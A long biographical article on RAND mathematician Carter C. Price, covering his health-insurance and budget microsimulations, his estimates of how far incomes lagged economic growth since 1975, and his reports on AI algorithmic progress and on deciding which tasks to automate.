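# Carter C. Price: mathematician and economic policy researcher at RAND

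## Education, career and work on policy models

Carter C. Price is an applied mathematician at RAND, a nonprofit US research organization that studies policy for governments and other clients. He builds computer models that estimate how a law or an economic change would affect people's incomes, their health insurance and the federal budget. Since 2024 he has also published on artificial intelligence.

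Legislators usually have to vote on a policy before anyone can observe its effects, so they rely on estimates. A proposal to expand a public health program, for instance, affects millions of households in different circumstances, and some households' choices change the prices others pay. Estimating the combined effect takes a lot of computation as well as economics, which is largely why a mathematician is useful in this work.

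### Education and posts

Price has a BA in mathematics and physics from Hendrix College and a PhD in applied mathematics from the University of Maryland, College Park, according to his undated biography on the website of Poynter, a journalism institute. He finished the doctorate in 2009 with Bruce Golden as his advisor. His dissertation, *Applications of Operations Research Models to Problems in Health Care*, is in operations research, the mathematics of running an organization well with limited resources. Half of it covers versions of the traveling salesman problem in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of places while also meeting a second goal. For example, a vehicle that collects blood from remote sites needs a short route from which it can also easily return to the depot.

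The other half came out of work with the University of Maryland Medical Center. Price found that a different mix of beds for patients recovering from heart surgery could significantly raise the unit's effective capacity. He also tried and failed to predict how many patients the hospital would hold. He then did a statistical analysis of how long patients stayed and unexpectedly found that surgeons were adjusting their discharges by day of the week, which improved their chances of having a free bed for the next case. His later models at RAND have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because people respond to the rules and shortages around them.

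Price worked at RAND before joining the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization concerned with inequality and growth, as a senior mathematician. He later returned to RAND. A short World Economic Forum biography from his time at Equitable Growth confirms that RAND came first. RAND's list of his publications, *Carter C. Price*, starts in 2010, and Equitable Growth's *Carter C. Price* dates his departure from the center to the middle of 2015. None of these pages gives the date he joined Equitable Growth or returned to RAND. His RAND titles drop from fourteen in 2013 to one in 2014 and pick up again in 2017, but this is at best a rough guide to those dates, because reports often appear well after their authors finish them.

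Back at RAND he became co-director of its Center for Scalable Computing and Analysis. HSToday's *Carter Price and Heidi Peters* lists that post as current, but Poynter lists it as a former one, so he has since left it. Neither page gives the date. Both describe him as a senior mathematician and as research quality assurance manager for RAND's Homeland Security Research Division. He also helps run RAND's budget modeling initiative. In RAND's February 2026 podcast *Breaking Down the Federal Budget*, the host introduced the economist Jeffrey Wenger as the initiative's co-director, and Wenger called Price "my co-lead".

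### Microsimulation and the COMPARE model

A microsimulation is a computer model that applies a policy to many individual people, households or firms and adds up the results. RAND launched its microsimulation of US health insurance, COMPARE, in 2005. In *Overview of the COMPARE Microsimulation Model*, Girosi, Cordova and colleagues (2009) explain that it was needed because candidates in the 2008 presidential race were proposing measures, such as requiring everyone to buy insurance, and there was little experience to judge their effects by. Price's name is on COMPARE analyses from 2010, the year the Affordable Care Act, the main US health reform of recent decades, became law.

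The model starts from a synthetic population. No single survey covers everything the modelers need, so they take people, families and incomes from one national survey, give each person the medical spending of a similar person in a second, and place workers in firms from a third. Each person has up to four options: no insurance, a plan from an employer, a plan bought individually, or a public program such as Medicaid, the federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes. The model scores each option in dollars as the value of the care it would bring, minus the premium, the expected out-of-pocket costs, and an amount for the risk that those costs turn out high. People take the option with the highest score, and families reconcile the choices of their members. Employers weigh a plan's value to their workers against the cost of offering it.

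Premiums depend on who enrolls. For each pool of insured people, the model sets

premium = average medical spending × share of spending that the plan covers × (1 + rate for administration and profit).

If healthy people leave a pool, average spending and the premium rise, and some of the remaining members reconsider. The program repeats the choices and premium calculations until both stop changing. The analyst then changes the rules, such as who may join Medicaid, and runs the program again. The estimated effect of the policy is the difference between the two stable results, with each simulated person weighted by the number of real people they represent.

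In an invented example, the population consists of three single adults, each representing 1,000 real people, and an individually bought plan costs $5,000 a year. Ana earns $14,000, has no offer of insurance at work and values coverage at $3,000, so she goes without. Ben earns $15,000 and Cal $60,000. They work for the same firm, whose plan costs each of them $1,500. Ben values coverage at $2,000 and Cal at $4,000, so both enroll, gaining $500 and $2,500. Running the plan costs the firm $2,700, less than the workers' combined gain of $3,000, so the firm offers it.

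Now the state offers free Medicaid to anyone who earns less than $16,000. Ana joins. Ben switches, because free coverage leaves him $2,000 ahead instead of $500. Only Cal's $2,500 is left to weigh against the plan's $2,700 cost to the firm, so the firm drops the plan. Cal will not pay $5,000 for coverage he values at $4,000, so he becomes uninsured. Medicaid has gained 2,000 members, but 1,000 people are still uninsured. If the plan had cost the firm $2,400, the firm would have kept it and nobody would be uninsured. A count of newly eligible people would miss this kind of indirect effect.

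The scoring is the method's weak point, because on the dollar calculation alone, some uninsured people who qualify for Medicaid should have enrolled. RAND's modelers add constants to the scores until the simulated choices match the observed ones, and they keep the same constants when they simulate a reform. This assumes that ignorance, paperwork and stigma deter people as much after the reform as before it. In return, the method can handle options that nobody has yet been offered. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, relied more on people's past responses to price. It forecast that the Affordable Care Act would reduce the number of uninsured people in 2016 by 25 million, compared with 29 million in COMPARE. The CBO also expected 6 million fewer people to have coverage through an employer, while COMPARE showed no change.

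### The 2013 Medicaid study

The Affordable Care Act opened Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to about 138 percent of the poverty level. In June 2012 the Supreme Court made this expansion optional for the states, and by April 2013 fourteen governors, including those of Texas, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, had said their states would opt out. In *For States That Opt Out of Medicaid Expansion*, Price and Eibner (2013) used COMPARE to estimate how outcomes in 2016 would differ if those fourteen states opted out rather than every state expanding the program.

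In the second case, 3.6 million fewer people would have insurance. Federal payments to the fourteen states would be $8.4 billion lower, and the states would spend about $1 billion more on uncompensated care, which is treatment that neither the patient nor an insurer pays for. Price and Eibner also tried alternatives such as a partial expansion, which made up only part of the loss. They concluded that states would do best to expand Medicaid. HuffPost's *Medicaid Expansion Denial Will Cost States Billions* quotes their statement that expansion would cost the states less than they would save on uncompensated care.

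California Healthline's *States That Opt Out of Medicaid Expansion Will Lose Billions in Funds* also reports that full expansion would prevent 90,000 deaths a year, or 71,000 if the fourteen states refused to expand. This figure deserves less confidence than the coverage estimate. COMPARE simulates insurance and spending, so estimating deaths requires a separate assumption about how many lives insurance saves.

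A later estimate gives some support to the coverage figure. *Medicaid Expansion, Health Coverage, and Spending*, from the health policy research organization KFF, calculated that 4.3 million fewer people would be uninsured if the twenty-one states that had still not expanded Medicaid in April 2015 did so. That is the same order of magnitude as 3.6 million for fourteen states. KFF put the additional federal Medicaid spending at $472 billion over ten years, far more per year than $8.4 billion, even allowing for the extra states. Part of the gap probably arises because the two figures count different things. In a state that doesn't expand Medicaid, some of the people who would have joined can get federal subsidies for private insurance instead, so the state's net loss of federal money is smaller than the Medicaid spending it forgoes.

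The effect on state budgets also depends on the year, so states needed figures for later years as well as 2016. The federal government paid the full cost of newly eligible Medicaid members through 2016, and its share then fell in steps to 90 percent. KFF's ten-year figure includes $38 billion in additional state Medicaid spending, before any savings elsewhere.

### Following people over time

COMPARE contrasts two settled states of the world and does not age its population, which limits its use for policies whose effect on a person depends on that person's past, such as those involving savings or debt. The 10Plan, a proposal on which Price had published at RAND in 2021, is one such policy. It would let people borrow from the federal government to pay for health care and repay the loan at a yearly rate that depends on their means. *The Longitudinal Health, Income, and Employment Model (LHIEM)*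 (Propp, Vardavas and colleagues, 2025), which has Price as one of its four authors, presents a microsimulation built to assess the plan that follows the same individuals from year to year.

The program starts each simulated year by changing every person's income, drawing the change from those that a long-running survey recorded for people of similar age, sex and income. A person whose income changes by more than 10 percent may also change insurance. The program then updates health, pregnancy and medical spending, removes those who die, and adds newborns and immigrants. Because many people have no medical spending in a year and a few spend a great deal, the program calculates spending in two parts. One equation gives the chance that a person spends anything, and a separate equation for each of seven groups gives the amount.

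Under the baseline assumptions, the 10Plan would cover about 46 million people who are uninsured or buy their own insurance. It would lower total health spending by $33 billion over 15 years, or about $48 per covered person per year. Out-of-pocket costs would fall much more, by an average of $1,343 per covered person per year. People who are now uninsured would pay more on average because they would use more care.

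These results depend heavily on assumptions about prices, as Propp and colleagues acknowledge. The model initially produced growth in medical spending of 6.9 percent a year, which the team scaled down to 5.1 percent to match projections for Medicare, the federal program for older people. After 15 years, spending would be about 29 percent higher at the original rate than at the adjusted one.

### Other work at RAND

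Less than half of Price's publications are about health insurance. He has also written on the future of the Army's budget, the purchasing schedule for aircraft carriers, and the model the Transportation Security Administration used to assess the risk of terrorism against air travel. He took part in studies of the aircraft the US Forest Service needs to fight wildfires and of predictive policing, the use of statistics to forecast where crime will occur. In 2020 he led analytic support for Virginia on COVID-19, which included a framework for judging competing models of the pandemic and a model of its spread during a hurricane. That year he also began publishing studies of how incomes have lagged behind economic growth, and in 2024 he published his first work on AI. He has submitted testimony to Congress and testified before state legislatures.

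### The RAND Budget Model

The RAND Budget Model is a set of tools for estimating how policies and economic changes affect federal revenue, spending and debt. Wenger says it aims to add up individuals' responses into effects on whole markets and to project those effects over decades. CBO usually estimates a bill's cost over ten years, so a program whose benefits come later, such as one that helps young children, can appear to have only costs.

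Wenger's main example is a bill that would give workers without a retirement plan a government account with matching contributions. RAND's team found that the program would pay for itself over about 25 years, because retirees with savings would rely less on Medicaid. A shorter projection would not have shown this, but the finding depends on decades of investment returns and on Medicaid's rules staying roughly the same.

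The tax side of the model is largely Price's work. Wenger says that Price "in essence built the tool" before the team had decided what to use it for. *Tax Code Analysis Tool 1.0* (Price, Bueno and colleagues, 2026) represents Title 26 of the US Code, the federal tax law, as a network that links its more than 1,900 sections to one another and to the concepts and kinds of taxpayer they cover. Users can look up which sections refer to a given section, find every provision on a topic, measure how complex the law is for a particular kind of taxpayer, and connect provisions to tax agency data on the money involved. The team uses language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, to read and label the text.

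RAND's *Federal Spending Mapping Tools* (2026) traces most federal spending to the people, communities and businesses that receive it. The Builder's Initiative funded the first version of this work. The RAND von Furstenberg Family Budget Model Initiative, which Wenger and Price lead, has funded it since.

Price's other collaborators on the budget include Vegard Nygaard and Akshaya Suresh. Price and Suresh wrote *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), and all three used the Budget Model in *Preliminary Strategies for Reducing the Burden of Federal Debt* (2025). Federal debt fell from 106 percent of gross domestic product at the end of the Second World War to 23 percent by 1974. CBO expects it to reach 156 percent by 2055. Nygaard, Price and Suresh used 80 years of data to examine how the earlier fall happened, then asked what it would take to return to 23 percent by 2055.

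The arithmetic behind the question is standard. If *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* the interest rate on it, *g* the growth rate of GDP and *p* the deficit before interest as a share of GDP, then

next year's *d* = *d* × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) + *p*.

Faster growth raises *g*, while higher taxes or lower spending reduce *p*. Default would also cut the debt, but the study excludes it. Growth of 3.2 percent a year after inflation for 30 years would be enough on its own, but that is double current projections, and Nygaard and colleagues concede it may not be feasible with an aging workforce. For more revenue, they point to corporations, which supplied 11 percent of federal receipts in 2024 and as much as 35 percent in 1950. Spending in the baseline grows 2 percent a year faster than inflation, and holding its growth to inflation would limit the debt ratio. Success would cut interest payments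 between 2025 and 2055 by 45 percent, or roughly $24 trillion of $52.8 trillion in constant dollars.

The study indicates roughly how much each of these would have to change, but it does not offer a plan. Wenger notes that the team did not use the detailed tax tools for it or propose particular tax measures. He also doubts that the postwar record applies easily today, because the United States then had a young and growing workforce, which raised revenue and output without hard decisions in Congress. The workforce is now barely growing, and there are more retirees to support.

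## Measuring how far incomes fell behind economic growth

Price's best-known study is *Trends in Income From 1975 to 2018* (2020), which he wrote with Kathryn Edwards, a labor economist who was then his colleague at RAND. They estimated that Americans in the bottom 90 percent would have had $2.5 trillion more in 2018 alone if their incomes had kept pace with the economy since 1975.

The analysis starts with the postwar years from 1947 to 1968, when family incomes in each fifth of the income distribution grew by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year after inflation, while GDP per person grew by just under 2 percent. After 1975, incomes at the top usually grew faster than GDP per person, and most other incomes grew more slowly.

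The Fair Work Center, a workers' rights organization in Seattle, funded the study. The entrepreneur Nick Hanauer helped instigate and pay for it, according to his podcast co-host David Goldstein in Pitchfork Economics' 2026 interview *The $79 Trillion Price of Inequality with Carter Price*. Hanauer has also given some support to the RAND Budget Model. He had been writing about the upward shift of income for years, so it is worth checking which of the study's choices widen the gap and which narrow it.

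### The data and the measure

Most of the data come from the Current Population Survey, in which the government asks roughly 100,000 people a year about their income. Price and Edwards counted wages, business and farm income, interest, rent and dividends, all before tax. They left out government transfers, such as Social Security, and employer benefits, such as health insurance. They used the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index to convert earlier incomes to 2018 dollars.

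The survey captures high incomes poorly. To protect privacy, the published data replace any income above a ceiling with a standard value, and many rich people decline to answer. Price and Edwards therefore used the World Inequality Database, which draws on tax records and gives the income thresholds and averages for slices of the top 10 percent, such as the 95th to the 99th percentile. For each slice they fitted a curve of the form αe^(βq), where *q* is income, choosing α and β so that the curve covered everyone in the slice and had the right average. They then assigned each respondent the income that matched their rank. This makes the survey consistent with the tax records while keeping its data on each person's race, sex and education.

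The measure itself, which they call omega (ω), is

ω = 100% × (realized income − reference income) / (counterfactual income − reference income).

Reference income is the 1975 level in 2018 dollars, and realized income is the 2018 level. Counterfactual income is what the 1975 level would have become if it had grown as fast as real GDP per person, which rose by 118 percent. An ω of zero means income only kept up with inflation, and an ω of 100 percent means it grew as fast as real GDP per person.

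Price and Edwards (2021), in *A New Approach to Measuring Income Inequality Over Recent Decades*, illustrate this with full-time, year-round workers aged 25 to 54. Income at the 25th percentile rose from $28,000 to $33,000, but would have reached $61,000 had it matched economic growth. ω is therefore 15 percent, the actual gain of $5,000 divided by the $33,000 gain that would have matched growth. These figures compare people at the same rank in different years and do not follow individuals.

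The formula uses cumulative growth over 43 years. Mean income in the top 1 percent of these workers rose from $289,000 to $1,384,000, for an ω of 321 percent, but its annual growth of about 3.7 percent was roughly twice the economy's 1.8 percent. RAND's *A $2.5 Trillion Question* (2020), a commentary by Price and Edwards, confuses ω with income growth. It gives income growth at the bottom as 13.5 percent, which was an earlier value of ω, but income actually rose by about 18 percent.

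### The $2.5 trillion estimate

Price and Edwards calculated the headline figure of $47 trillion separately, using a simpler method. The taxable income of the bottom 90 percent equaled 46.05 percent of the economy in 1975 and 34.1 percent in 2018. In 2018, when the economy was about $20.6 trillion, that difference of 11.95 percentage points amounted to $2.457 trillion. They repeated this calculation for every year since 1975, converted the gaps to 2018 dollars and added them up.

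The gap was $25 billion in 1976, passed $1 trillion in the late 1990s, and has stayed between $2.4 trillion and $2.5 trillion since 2014. Price has said that 1975 was close to the peak for the bottom 90 percent, but starting from the 1979 share would still give a gap of about $2.3 trillion.

Based on the income shares in the paper, an extra $2.5 trillion would raise the income of the bottom 90 percent by about 35 percent, from roughly $7.0 trillion to $9.5 trillion. The abstract and the 2021 brief both give the increase as 67 percent, which looks wrong. That figure may have been taken by mistake from elsewhere in the paper, where 67 percent is the bottom 90 percent's share of taxable income in 1975.

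The total surprised Price, who told Pitchfork Economics in 2020 that he would have guessed "something around a trillion". He also said in the interview that the bottom 90 percent were "getting a smaller slice of a smaller pie", because wages had shrunk as a share of the economy and so had the bottom 90 percent's share of wages. The study used a broader definition of income, though, and by that definition taxable income was 68 or 69 percent of the economy in both years. Nearly all of the $2.5 trillion therefore reflects how that income was divided among people.

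Most of the money went to the top 1 percent, whose share of taxable income rose from 9 to 22 percent, while the share of the next 9 percent rose only from 25 to 28 percent. Price gave a similar account in WhoWhatWhy's *Proof Positive of the Winner-Take-All Economy*, adding that some of the money went into "higher depreciation costs".

### Differences by race and sex

Among full-time, year-round workers aged 25 to 54, median incomes in 2018 dollars were as follows.

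| Group | 1975 | 2018 | Counterfactual | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $50,000 | $57,000 | $109,000 | 12% |
| White women | $28,000 | $47,000 | $61,000 | 58% |
| Black men | $38,000 | $45,000 | $83,000 | 16% |
| Black women | $27,000 | $40,000 | $59,000 | 41% |
| Other men | $46,000 | $62,000 | $100,000 | 30% |
| Other women | $33,000 | $51,000 | $72,000 | 46% |

Women gained more than men in every group but still earned less. Income for white men at the 25th percentile fell from $38,000 to $36,000. At the 90th percentile, ω was 74 percent for white men and 54 percent for Black men, so the racial gap among high-earning men widened. Price told WhoWhatWhy he had not expected to find that inequality among white men "has grown faster than inequality in general".

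A high ω does not necessarily mean that a group was treated fairly, because the counterfactual starts each group from its own 1975 income. If every group had scored 100 percent, the racial and gender gaps of 1975 would have remained in full. Edwards made this point in the same interview and said that she and Price were working on what the right rate of growth for each group would be.

The median full-time worker with only a high school diploma earned $39,000 in 1975 and $38,000 in 2018. The median for workers with some college also fell slightly. The median for college graduates rose from $55,000 to $72,000, but even this was an ω of only 26 percent. The overall median rose partly because the number of graduates nearly quadrupled, which can hide the losses among less educated workers.

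### The extension to 2023

Price updated the estimate in a February 2025 paper. In the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*, he puts the gap at $3.9 trillion in 2023 and $79 trillion since 1975. He attributes the increase to inflation, growing inequality and the longer period, and mentions no change of method in the abstract.

The totals suggest that the underlying data did change. Restating the earlier $47 trillion in 2023 dollars adds $8 trillion to $10 trillion, which leaves at least $22 trillion of the new total for the five added years, or about $4.5 trillion a year. That is more than the gap in 2023, so either the gap was unusually large in some of the other added years or the figures for earlier years rose. *Nearly $80 Trillion Redistributed from the Bottom 90% to the Top 1%*, a March 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Bernie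 Sanders, also points to a change. It cites the new paper as showing that the bottom 90 percent received less than 47 percent of taxable income in 2019. The original study put their share at 50 percent in 2018, and a fall of three points in one year would be abrupt.

Sanders described the $79 trillion as wealth that had moved from the bottom 90 percent to the top 1 percent. The figure is a sum of annual pre-tax incomes, and as Price had said in 2020, it does not translate directly into wealth, because people would have paid tax on the money and spent much of it. The release also repeats the confusion about ω, giving the growth of top incomes as 321.6 percent when it was about 379 percent.

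### What the counterfactual leaves out

Neither study identifies a cause. "We looked at what was going on, not why it was going on," Price said in the 2026 interview with Pitchfork Economics. Falling union membership, technology and trade are all possible causes, and the calculation is consistent with any mix of them.

The estimate also assumes that GDP would have been the same if incomes had been more equal. Price thinks a more equal economy might have grown faster, which would make the estimate too low, but he concedes that this is "not a clear cut case". The effect on GDP probably depends on how the country would have kept incomes more equal. Better schooling, for instance, could have raised output, while very high tax rates could have reduced it.

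The figures for individual workers have another problem, which is that GDP per person grew partly because a larger share of the population went to work. Between 1975 and 2018 the US population grew by about 50 percent, but the number of adults with an income grew by 76 percent. If each of them had received an income that kept pace with GDP per person, their combined income would have grown about a sixth more than the economy did. Perfectly even growth would therefore have given everyone an ω of about 74 percent rather than 100 percent. The $2.5 trillion estimate avoids this problem because it holds a share of the economy constant.

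The popular claim that typical incomes would have doubled is therefore too strong. Sanders's office made this claim about median household income. In 2026, Hanauer said much the same about the median worker, and Price replied that it was "in that ballpark". Even the 2020 paper's counterfactual raises median family income by only about 70 percent, from $42,000 to $71,000. The same problem may inflate the paper's rough estimate that payroll tax receipts would have been 36 percent higher and federal income tax receipts 26 percent higher.

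### The dispute over how to measure income

The choice of price index has a large effect on ω. Replacing the PCE index with a version of the consumer price index raises the 1975 median for full-time workers from $42,000 to $47,000 and lowers ω from 16 to 5.5 percent. Price and Edwards used the index that shows more income growth, which works against their sponsors' case. The cumulative total rises only from $47 trillion to $48.6 trillion, and the 2018 gap does not change because it compares shares within a single year.

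Taxes also make little difference to the middle of the income distribution. Price and Edwards estimated family incomes after federal tax and found an ω of 27 percent at the median, against 24 percent before tax. Family size matters more, because the number of single adults, with or without children, grew much faster than the number of married couples, which pulled the median family income down. Among married couples who both worked full time, median income before tax rose from $74,000 to $121,000, an ω of 54 percent.

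The omission of transfers is more serious, since programs such as Social Security and food assistance have grown. Hardy, Holla and colleagues, in *Inequality in the United States*, counted both taxes and transfers and still found that inequality in household income rose by more than 25 percent between 1975 and 2022. The timing is also disputed. *The Myth of the 1%*, published by AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, uses CBO data to show that inequality after taxes and transfers rose by 29 percent from 1979 to 2007 and then fell by more than 5 percent by 2019. Price and Edwards's table fits this better than their headline does. The bottom 90 percent's income was 34.0 percent of the economy in 2007 and 34.1 percent in 2018, so in the original data nearly all of the decline came before the financial crisis.

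Price and Edwards used taxable income because the value of employer benefits is hard to assess and wages alone would miss the shift of income from labor to capital. They chose GDP per person as the benchmark because most incomes had roughly kept pace with it before 1975. In their commentary, they accepted two objections as "fair". GDP includes the depreciation of equipment, which is nobody's income, and their income measure excludes health insurance. Depreciation and health insurance have both grown since 1975, which makes incomes appear to lag further behind than they do.

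The sharpest disagreement is about how much top incomes have risen. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Auten and Splinter (2024) argue that studies based on individual tax returns exaggerate this rise because tax law, marriage rates and the kinds of income that go untaxed have changed. For example, the tax reform of 1986 encouraged business owners to report profits on their personal returns instead of through a corporation. In Price and Edwards's table, the gap jumps from $283 billion in 1987 to $464 billion in 1988, and some of that increase may come from the change in reporting. After their adjustments, Auten and Splinter put the top 1 percent's income about $1.1 trillion a year below the estimate of Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists whose work underlies the World Inequality Database.

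That adjustment has its own problems. Much of the difference comes from income that people hide from the tax authorities. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, Auten and Splinter's method implies that more than 70 percent of the business income of the bottom 99 percent goes untaxed, compared with 20 percent for the top 1 percent. Brookings' own results, based on a survey of household finances, were closer to those of Piketty, Saez and Zucman. Equitable Growth, Price's former employer, also objects in *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* to how Auten and Splinter assign government spending and deficits to households.

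Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, doubt that any measure can settle the question. Tax returns record the incomes of real individuals, but the share of national income they cover has fallen from about 70 percent in the late 1970s to about 60 percent in recent years. A broader measure requires researchers to decide who received the rest. If Auten and Splinter are right about top incomes, the $2.5 trillion estimate is too high, perhaps by a lot, because most of it consists of the top 1 percent's gains. Their criticism of tax data hardly affects the finding that middle incomes grew slowly, which rests mainly on the survey.

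## Studies of AI progress and the automation of knowledge work

Price began publishing on AI in 2024. Unlike his income studies, which look back over four decades, these publications are mostly about what may happen next and how organizations should prepare for it.

RAND's *Carter C. Price — Publications* lists two AI titles for 2024, neither of which is a research study of his own. *Artificial Intelligence and Homeland Security* (Price, Yeung and Kotila, 2024) is a video of a panel discussion about how AI might help the Department of Homeland Security and what risks it poses across the department's missions. *Leading with Artificial Intelligence* (Slama, Lim and Yeung, 2024) is a collection of short essays for civilian and military leaders whose staff will have to use AI. Its 43 contributors, including Gates, Huang and Price, wrote on subjects such as chatbots for training staff and the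 difficulty of keeping AI specialists in government.

AI took up more of Price's work in 2025, though RAND's pages do not give his reasons for taking up the subject. His publications that year include a paper on rethinking policy for general-purpose AI and his study with Suresh of federal revenue. RAND had by then set up an initiative to rethink social and economic policy. *Rethinking Social and Economic Policy Systems* lists the adoption of AI across the economy among the problems for which policy analysis had not yet prepared governments. The initiative's first volume, which *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025) introduces, is about AI. Its researchers saw possible benefits for productivity and the federal debt but had "limited visibility" into effects on the labor market.

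### The 2025 report on algorithmic progress

In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), Price, Alkire and Ahmadi tried to project where algorithmic progress in AI would come from in the near future. Algorithmic progress is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. They looked at three older fields, numerical analysis (the study of approximate calculation), operations research and computer science, to decide what counts as an improvement and to learn how new algorithms usually arrive.

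Progress in those fields is often easy to state. The fast Fourier transform, a method for finding the frequencies in a signal, cut the work for *n* measurements from about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*, which is roughly 50,000 times less work for a million measurements. Other cases are less clear-cut. Strassen's method of multiplying matrices needs fewer multiplications than the standard method, but it adds enough other work that it is faster only for large matrices. The simplex method, widely used in operations research, can take exponentially long on specially constructed problems but is quick on most real ones. Language models are even harder to compare, because they may differ in the quality of their answers as well as the computation they need, and both quality and computation depend on the training data.

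Price and his co-authors identified two channels that could have a large effect. One is better training data, which developers can get by generating synthetic data (program-generated text or worked problems) or by removing poor material from existing data. The other is an algorithm that improves on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by learning more from the same data or needing less computation. A standard transformer compares each piece of a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons.

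The report's three scenarios depend on which of these channels delivers. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022 helps to show why:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are positive constants, and *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became.

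If developers run out of useful data, *D* stops growing. A larger model then reduces only the middle term, and the last term sets a floor. In that case, Price and colleagues expect small, focused AI systems to dominate the market. In their second scenario, developers find or synthesize more data, but new algorithms cannot extract much from it (a low value of *b*). Work on large models could continue, but small ones would probably still dominate. In the third scenario, data are abundant and algorithms use them more efficiently, so "ever-larger models" remain a significant factor in AI research.

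### What later evidence shows about the scenarios

The best evidence on data limits comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

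This would be hard to explain if a shortage of data had been holding models back. However, the test material was OpenAI's own code, so part of the improvement may reflect a greater emphasis on code in training. The trend also combines the effects of larger models, better data and better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the last two. They took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the newer recipes. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

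Both of the report's channels therefore produced gains, and data produced more. But the newer collections drew on wider searches of the web as well as better filtering, so the result does not show how much synthetic data contributed. The experiment was also very small, with its largest training runs using 10^19 operations, perhaps a million times fewer than a leading model needs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements in method do little or even do harm at small scale, and become more valuable as training runs grow. Strassen's matrix method behaves the same way. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated how much improved model designs contribute at the frontier.

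In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the prices of using small and large AI models from April 2024 to October 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed. Among the models that offered the best value, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a result that cost $1,000 one year would cost $100 to $200 the next.

Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To exclude these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone may download and run, since competition between hosts should keep prices near cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This average covers a wide range of rates. On a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only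 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Small models benefit from this trend, because a cheap model can soon do what once required an expensive one. Yet Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed level or risen. Developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned at greater length, and these reached the top scores. This is closer to the third scenario than to a market in which larger models no longer have an advantage.

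Anthropic, another leading AI developer, has published its pretraining losses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that they fell over time, as OpenAI's did. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes.

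Overall, the evidence favors the third scenario. Data did not become a binding limit by late 2026, and algorithms continued to advance. It is less clear that "ever-larger" describes what followed, because a falling loss does not show how much of the improvement came from larger models. Some progress also came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. This fits the report's two channels only loosely, although one could regard the model's own attempts as a kind of synthetic data.

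None of these studies measures how the world's AI use is split between small and large models, so the report's projections about the market are largely untested. Small models could handle most everyday requests even while large ones lead in research.

### Deciding which tasks to automate

Price's *Automating Knowledge Work* (May 2026) offers a framework for deciding, task by task, which work an organization should hand over to AI models. It rates each task on four criteria, roughly defined here: criticality (how much harm a mistake would do), accuracy (how correct the output is compared with what the task requires), novelty (how far new cases depart from familiar ones) and observability (how easily someone can tell that a mistake has occurred). The ratings point to one of three arrangements: a person approves every output, a person supervises the system, or the system works on its own.

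In a hypothetical example, a state Medicaid office receives 10,000 applications a month and wants AI to read applicants' pay stubs and record their incomes. Criticality is high because a wrong figure could cause a family to lose its insurance. In trials the system is right 98 percent of the time, which is good but would still mean 200 errors a month. Novelty is low because most pay stubs look alike. Observability is high while a clerk has the pay stub, but low afterwards, because a family the office wrongly turns down may never complain.

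With that much at stake and that many errors, the office should have a clerk approve each figure. Automation would still be worthwhile. If reading a pay stub and recording the income takes five minutes by hand and checking the result takes one minute, the monthly workload falls from 833 hours to 167, plus about 17 hours to redo the mistakes.

The right answer could differ for similar tasks. If the system became far more accurate and the office could compare its figures with employers' wage records, a supervisor might only need to check mismatches and a random sample. Self-employed applicants send less predictable documents, so a clerk would probably keep approving those. Sorting incoming mail by subject could be fully automatic, because a misdirected letter causes a short delay and the recipient will notice the mistake.

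Getting the ratings right is the hard part, because accuracy changes with each new model and an office would need to repeat its trials. Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds, because people who check long runs of correct output tend to stop looking closely. In the example, a clerk would see 49 correct figures for every wrong one.

### The loss of expertise

Price also warns that automation can erode expertise. Staff who no longer do a task get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn it. This is a problem for the framework because approval and supervision both require someone who can recognize a bad answer. An arrangement that is safe at first may become less safe after the people who used to do the work by hand have retired.

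Price (2026) takes the point further in an October commentary, *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, arguing that society could lose essential skills merely because people expect AI to replace them. Students will not pay for years of training if they think the career is about to disappear, and employers and governments may close training programs too early. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that medicine should stop training radiologists, which looks premature ten years later.

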